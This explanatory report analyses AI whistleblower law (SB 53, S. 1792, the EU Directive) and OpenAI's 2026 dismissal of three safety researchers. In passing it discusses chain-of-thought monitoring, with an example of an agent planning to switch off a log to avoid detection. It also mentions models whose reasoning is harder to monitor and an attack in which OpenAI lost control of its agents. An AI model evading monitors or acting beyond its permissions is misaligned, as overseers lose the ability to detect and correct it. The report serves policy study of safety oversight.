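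SB 53 meets part of the "Right to Warn" letter's second principle. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The letter also asked for an independent organisation to receive reports, which California does not require.

Illinois's general whistleblower law may matter more than SB 315 to an engineer who maintains servers, because it protects workers who report danger regardless of their job or the death toll.

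The EU protects only reports of legal breaches. This limit excludes fewer reports than it would in the United States, because failing to deal with a serious danger can itself breach the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, more than eight months before the EU's Whistleblower Directive began protecting people who report breaches of the Act. Under the Directive, authorities normally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

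However, most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the EU's AI Office a tip, but if she is fired for it, an American court is unlikely to order her reinstatement under a European directive. Her main protection is anonymity, which is weak if only five people knew what she reported.

### What happens to people who report

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures closely match those in a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from customers and suppliers as well as staff. Employees supplied about half of the tips, so they uncovered closer to 20% of detected frauds.

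A study of larger frauds produced a similar number. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17% and the SEC for 7%. Auditors accounted for only 10%, despite having full-time access to the accounts and a professional duty to check them, which is a good reason not to rely on audits alone.

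In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported that after speaking up they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A nervous engineer is likely to hear about this figure, though it probably overstates the danger of speaking up in general, because it relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out anyone who reported a problem quietly and saw it fixed.

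The study also suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

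S. 1792 offers whistleblowers no reward (Legal 500). Adding one would be difficult because rewards are normally a share of a penalty, and companies pay no penalty for dangers that are legal. Even a breach of SB 53 would fund only a small reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield at most $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Tying rewards to penalties also gives workers a reason to wait until the company has clearly broken the law, even though the most valuable warning would come earlier.

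The comparison with fraud is also limited because a fraud has usually already happened and left records, while a warning that a model might escape its developer's control is partly a forecast, on which competent colleagues may disagree. Protection based on reasonable belief addresses this problem for workers, but the agency that receives the report also needs people who can judge it. For this reason, Ganz and Koch want any such agency to have technical expertise in AI.

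### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers can reasonably object that a whistleblower's report may expose their secrets. Explaining why a model is dangerous sometimes means explaining how the company trained it, which a competitor or foreign government would pay a lot to know. S. 1792 lets workers take that information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary widely in how well they protect it. A member who read it out during a debate would have constitutional immunity.

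Most warnings do not require such detail. An engineer can report that monitoring was off for a weekend without describing the model's architecture. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so someone who stole files or published a model's weights could not rely on it. Its protection for reports of security lapses should also help companies keep their secrets, since the staff who work with a model are best placed to notice that a thief could copy it.

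The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a leak. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He says the document was a harmless safety paper that he had shared with outside researchers for comments, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak protection against foreign theft. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. S. 1792 would probably have protected him for sending the memo, because it described a security lapse to people who could act on it. The bill would not have protected him for sharing the other document with outsiders.

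S. 1792 protects only "lawful" disclosures, which could exclude some that reveal trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A worker who revealed a secret to explain a danger that breaks no law would not have that immunity. The company could sue, or argue that the disclosure was unlawful and so S. 1792 did not protect it. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to every report the bill is meant to protect. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from both civil and criminal liability, and the EU Directive protects workers who reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believed it was necessary to expose a breach.

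### What the drafting guide would add

Several of the guide's other recommendations address how AI companies work, including one on "duty speech", meaning warnings that are part of a person's job. If a safety researcher writes critical reports every week, an employer may argue that the reports were routine work and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to include a clause explicitly rejecting that argument. Without it, people hired to find dangers could have weaker protection than colleagues who come across one by accident.

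They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days after a report was retaliation, as California's general whistleblower law does. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work might file a report to gain some protection, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of the poor work. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, when the ordinary burden of proof would apply.

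The guide recommends fines that rise with a company's revenue and criminal liability for managers who retaliate. A federal criminal law already bans retaliation, but it protects only people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, so it has the same gap as most of the civil laws.

The guide is more cautious than the "Right to Warn" letter about going public. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they advise against including this protection in a US law because it would be unprecedented. "Unprecedented" is too strong, since federal employees already have some protection when they speak to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut the number of marshals on flights.

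Extending this to private companies would be a large step, and companies would strongly oppose it. Adopting the EU Directive's conditions would make it easier to defend. The Directive protects a public disclosure if the worker has already reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Under a similar American rule, an engineer who had told a federal agency about a broken monitoring system and heard nothing for three months could tell a journalist that it was still broken, without revealing how the model works.

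## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing its secrets and say their contact with outside safety groups was part of their work. The case is difficult for whistleblower law because much of the dispute concerns conversations with outside evaluators, and neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill, S. 1792, names evaluators as people to whom a worker can safely report.

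### The researchers and their warnings

In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he studied why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later tested OpenAI's models for misalignment. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. A petition for pacing was signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

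Their main shared concern was the "chain of thought", the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. If an agent writes that it will switch off a log to avoid detection, someone reading the text may be able to stop it. OpenAI's researchers used these records to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, urging companies to preserve this evidence. A model that does more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but people would be able to read less of that reasoning.

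In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised the contact. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

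METR had also contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation and had argued internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, did not want outsiders to see the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

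### From a leak inquiry to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him.

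California generally bars employers from demanding access to a worker's personal messages, but allows them to request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation, so the phone checks were not obviously unlawful. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI did not at first identify the researchers or the information they had allegedly shared. The researchers later made public what they say the company told them.

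| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
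| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes |

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had undermined their work. They also mentioned rumours about a board-level memo, but said nobody had put that allegation to them.

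OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, 2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

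### What is agreed and what remains unproven

The two sides agree on several points. Korbak used Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved, though the company says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang had access to the executive's inbox, and OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. The company also says it "strongly" agrees with the letter's recommendations.

Balesni says OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", in a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak believes the reason was his months of warnings about monitoring. OpenAI denies both claims.

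Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, who received it or which written rule they broke. The researchers have not published their chats with Greenblatt, some of which have presumably disappeared. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

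Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. The letter cannot compel OpenAI to reply, but Democrats will control the next Congress, whose committees can issue subpoenas.

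As of early December, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. California's lawsuit of 16 November is about the Hugging Face attack, not their dismissal.

### Were they covered, and did their warnings qualify?

If the three worked in California, SB 53 almost certainly covered them, because dealing with safety risks was their job.

It is less clear whether their warnings qualified, because a warning about danger must concern a catastrophic risk. A warning from Korbak that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor could qualify if he explained what the model might do unobserved and how that could cause harm on the scale the law requires.

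Balesni's proposal is a weaker candidate for whistleblower protection. It asked the whole industry to avoid a type of design, so a court might treat it as a policy argument rather than information about a danger at OpenAI. Wang's view that AI development is moving too fast is even more general.

An employee can also qualify for protection by reporting a breach of SB 53, for example if OpenAI had failed to provide the level of monitoring it promised in its safety framework. None of the researchers has clearly made that accusation in public.

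If S. 1792 became law, the researchers would face a different difficulty. The bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, and OpenAI could cite its published research on monitoring as its response. The researchers would then have to argue that publishing research is an inadequate response if the company is also building models that are harder to monitor.

### A manager, an attorney general and METR

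Even a qualifying warning is protected only if it goes to the right person. Suppose Korbak had discovered that nobody was monitoring a dangerous model at weekends, and that this broke a promise in OpenAI's safety framework. The table shows how his protection would depend on whom he told.

| Recipient | SB 53 | California's general whistleblower law | S. 1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| His manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
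| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Probably protected, as a report to law enforcement |
| METR | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Telling a manager is the simplest way to raise a concern, but it may achieve nothing. According to Constantin, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

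Attorney General Rob Bonta has the power to act on a warning, and he had good reason to want one. He served a subpoena on OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An employee protected by SB 53 could have supplied some of the missing information. In their public accounts, the three researchers describe contact with managers, executives, a board member and outside safety groups, but do not mention reporting to any public authority.

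METR could probably have understood a technical warning faster than a manager under pressure to release a model or a lawyer in Bonta's office. But METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority or part of OpenAI's management. California's general law also protects people who give information to an investigation by a public body, but that protection doesn't apply here, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate.

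S. 1792 is slightly more likely to cover reports to outside evaluators, since it protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate or act. METR would probably not meet that description, because it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture would be more likely to, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate its models. The bill could therefore protect a report to Accenture but not one to METR, the more independent evaluator.

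The best-practice guide by Ganz and Koch has the same gap. It recommends protecting evaluators and their staff as potential whistleblowers, but the only outside recipients it lists are government bodies and members of Congress.

California's general whistleblower law protects a report of a legal breach whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. SB 53's protection for reports of danger doesn't include that clause. A court should still protect reports made as part of the job, because SB 53 applies only to people whose job is to deal with safety risks, and excluding their ordinary work would leave very little protected. But this would not expand the list of recipients to whom employees can make protected reports. Korbak's job included talking to METR, which is a good answer to the charge that he should not have talked to it, but doesn't make those conversations protected reports.

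### How a court would treat a confidentiality breach

If Korbak sued under SB 53 over his warnings to managers, he would have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. He could point to the timing and to OpenAI dismissing three outspoken safety researchers at once. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

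A real breach of confidentiality would be such a reason. If OpenAI produced messages in which he had sent details of a model's architecture to an outsider, it would probably win, even if some managers also wanted him gone. If it could show only that he had used Signal, he would ask whether colleagues who did the same had kept their jobs. Korbak says disappearing messages are considered a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many of OpenAI's staff use them without punishment, the company would struggle to show that it would have dismissed him for this alone.

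Once disappearing messages are deleted, OpenAI cannot prove their contents, and the researchers cannot use them to show that they removed every secret. OpenAI has the heavier burden of proof, and it would also have to show a judge the evidence it has kept from the public, although a court can seal documents that contain trade secrets.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, which could hurt his case. If OpenAI proved that this was the true and only reason, it could win, because communicating with METR is not a protected act. His other claim, that the company was punishing him for his internal warnings and used METR as a pretext, would serve him better under current law.

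The 90-day presumption of retaliation in California's general law could help an employee in Balesni's position. For a dismissal on 1 October, the 90 days would reach back to 3 July and cover his August proposal. But the employee's report must concern a breach of law, and the researchers have mostly described dangers. The law also lets an employer act against a worker who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is close to what OpenAI alleges.

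### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI has secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how Astra was built could save a lot of time and money, and even Anthropic's more generous agreement with METR excludes model architecture. Greenblatt worked at one safety group while under contract to another, so a secret he received could easily have spread without any bad intent. OpenAI had given Korbak a channel on its own Slack, and a company can reasonably object when staff discuss a sensitive investigation elsewhere, in self-deleting messages it cannot see, particularly after a leak.

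OpenAI had also tolerated much criticism from its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes a post by Korbak saying he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang was one of 394 employees who signed the pacing petition, so her signature alone can hardly explain her dismissal. Mowshowitz is generally sceptical of OpenAI's account, but accepts that the company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining further.

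### The case for the researchers

The researchers' best argument is that OpenAI assigned them work that required close contact with outsiders, then dismissed them over that contact without identifying a rule they had broken. The company had never been through anything like the Hugging Face investigation, and they say it was writing its policies as the work went on. Balesni says he had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt. If he did, a complaint that they spoke "too much" is justified only if he exceeded a clear limit.

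OpenAI's explanations are also hard to reconcile. It said it would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and Wang describes what sounds like one. It then said that her access to the inbox was not the problem, but it has not said publicly what was. There may be a good answer, such as something it found in the emails or messages. All three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

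The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI retaliated. The company holds most of the documents that could show it did not, so its silence is a fair reason not to clear it, though it doesn't prove the researchers right. The dismissals may damage outside evaluation either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His account is second-hand, but caution would be a natural response to three dismissals that nobody outside the company can explain. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to abandon evaluators. That has not happened, since the company went ahead with agreements with METR and three other groups in November, but those agreements will be less useful if employees are afraid to speak.

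### Clauses that would settle such a case in advance

California could deal with most of this by adding three requirements to SB 53:

1. Any evaluator that has an agreement with a developer counts as a protected recipient of reports about danger or breaches of the law.
2. The developer gives staff written rules on which channels they may use with evaluators and which information they may not share.
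3. A developer that dismisses a covered employee states the reason in writing within a week, including the rule, the conduct and the approximate date.

The first clause needs a limit to protect trade secrets. An employee should be able to tell METR that nobody monitored a model over a weekend, but shouldn't be free to send METR the model's full design. The law could protect employees who disclose secret details only when those details are needed to explain the danger and the evaluator has agreed to keep them confidential.

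The second clause must address the problem that led people to use Signal. Staff may not speak freely on a channel their managers can read, but a company cannot investigate a leak if the messages delete themselves. The evaluator could keep the messages for a fixed period and release them only to a court or an agreed neutral investigator. This may seem strange to an American employer, but there is some precedent in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which already allows a company to appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel.

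Companies are likely to resist the third clause the most, because a former employee can use a written reason as evidence in court. A specific reason can also hurt a company's reputation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner exactly which action it had fired him for in 2024, and that the explanation made the company look worse. The company could give the employee the secret parts of the reason in a confidential annex. To stop a company from inventing a better reason later, the law could bar it from relying in court on conduct it knew about but left out of the notice.

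With these rules in place, the dispute over Korbak would have been much narrower. If OpenAI had said in its notice that he sent architectural details over a forbidden channel, he could have challenged that specific claim. If it had said only that he talked to METR too much, he would have had a strong case for reinstatement.

OpenAI could adopt the second and third clauses without waiting for the legislature by writing them into its safety framework, which SB 53 would then require it to follow. The researchers asked for part of this in their letter, which urged the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.
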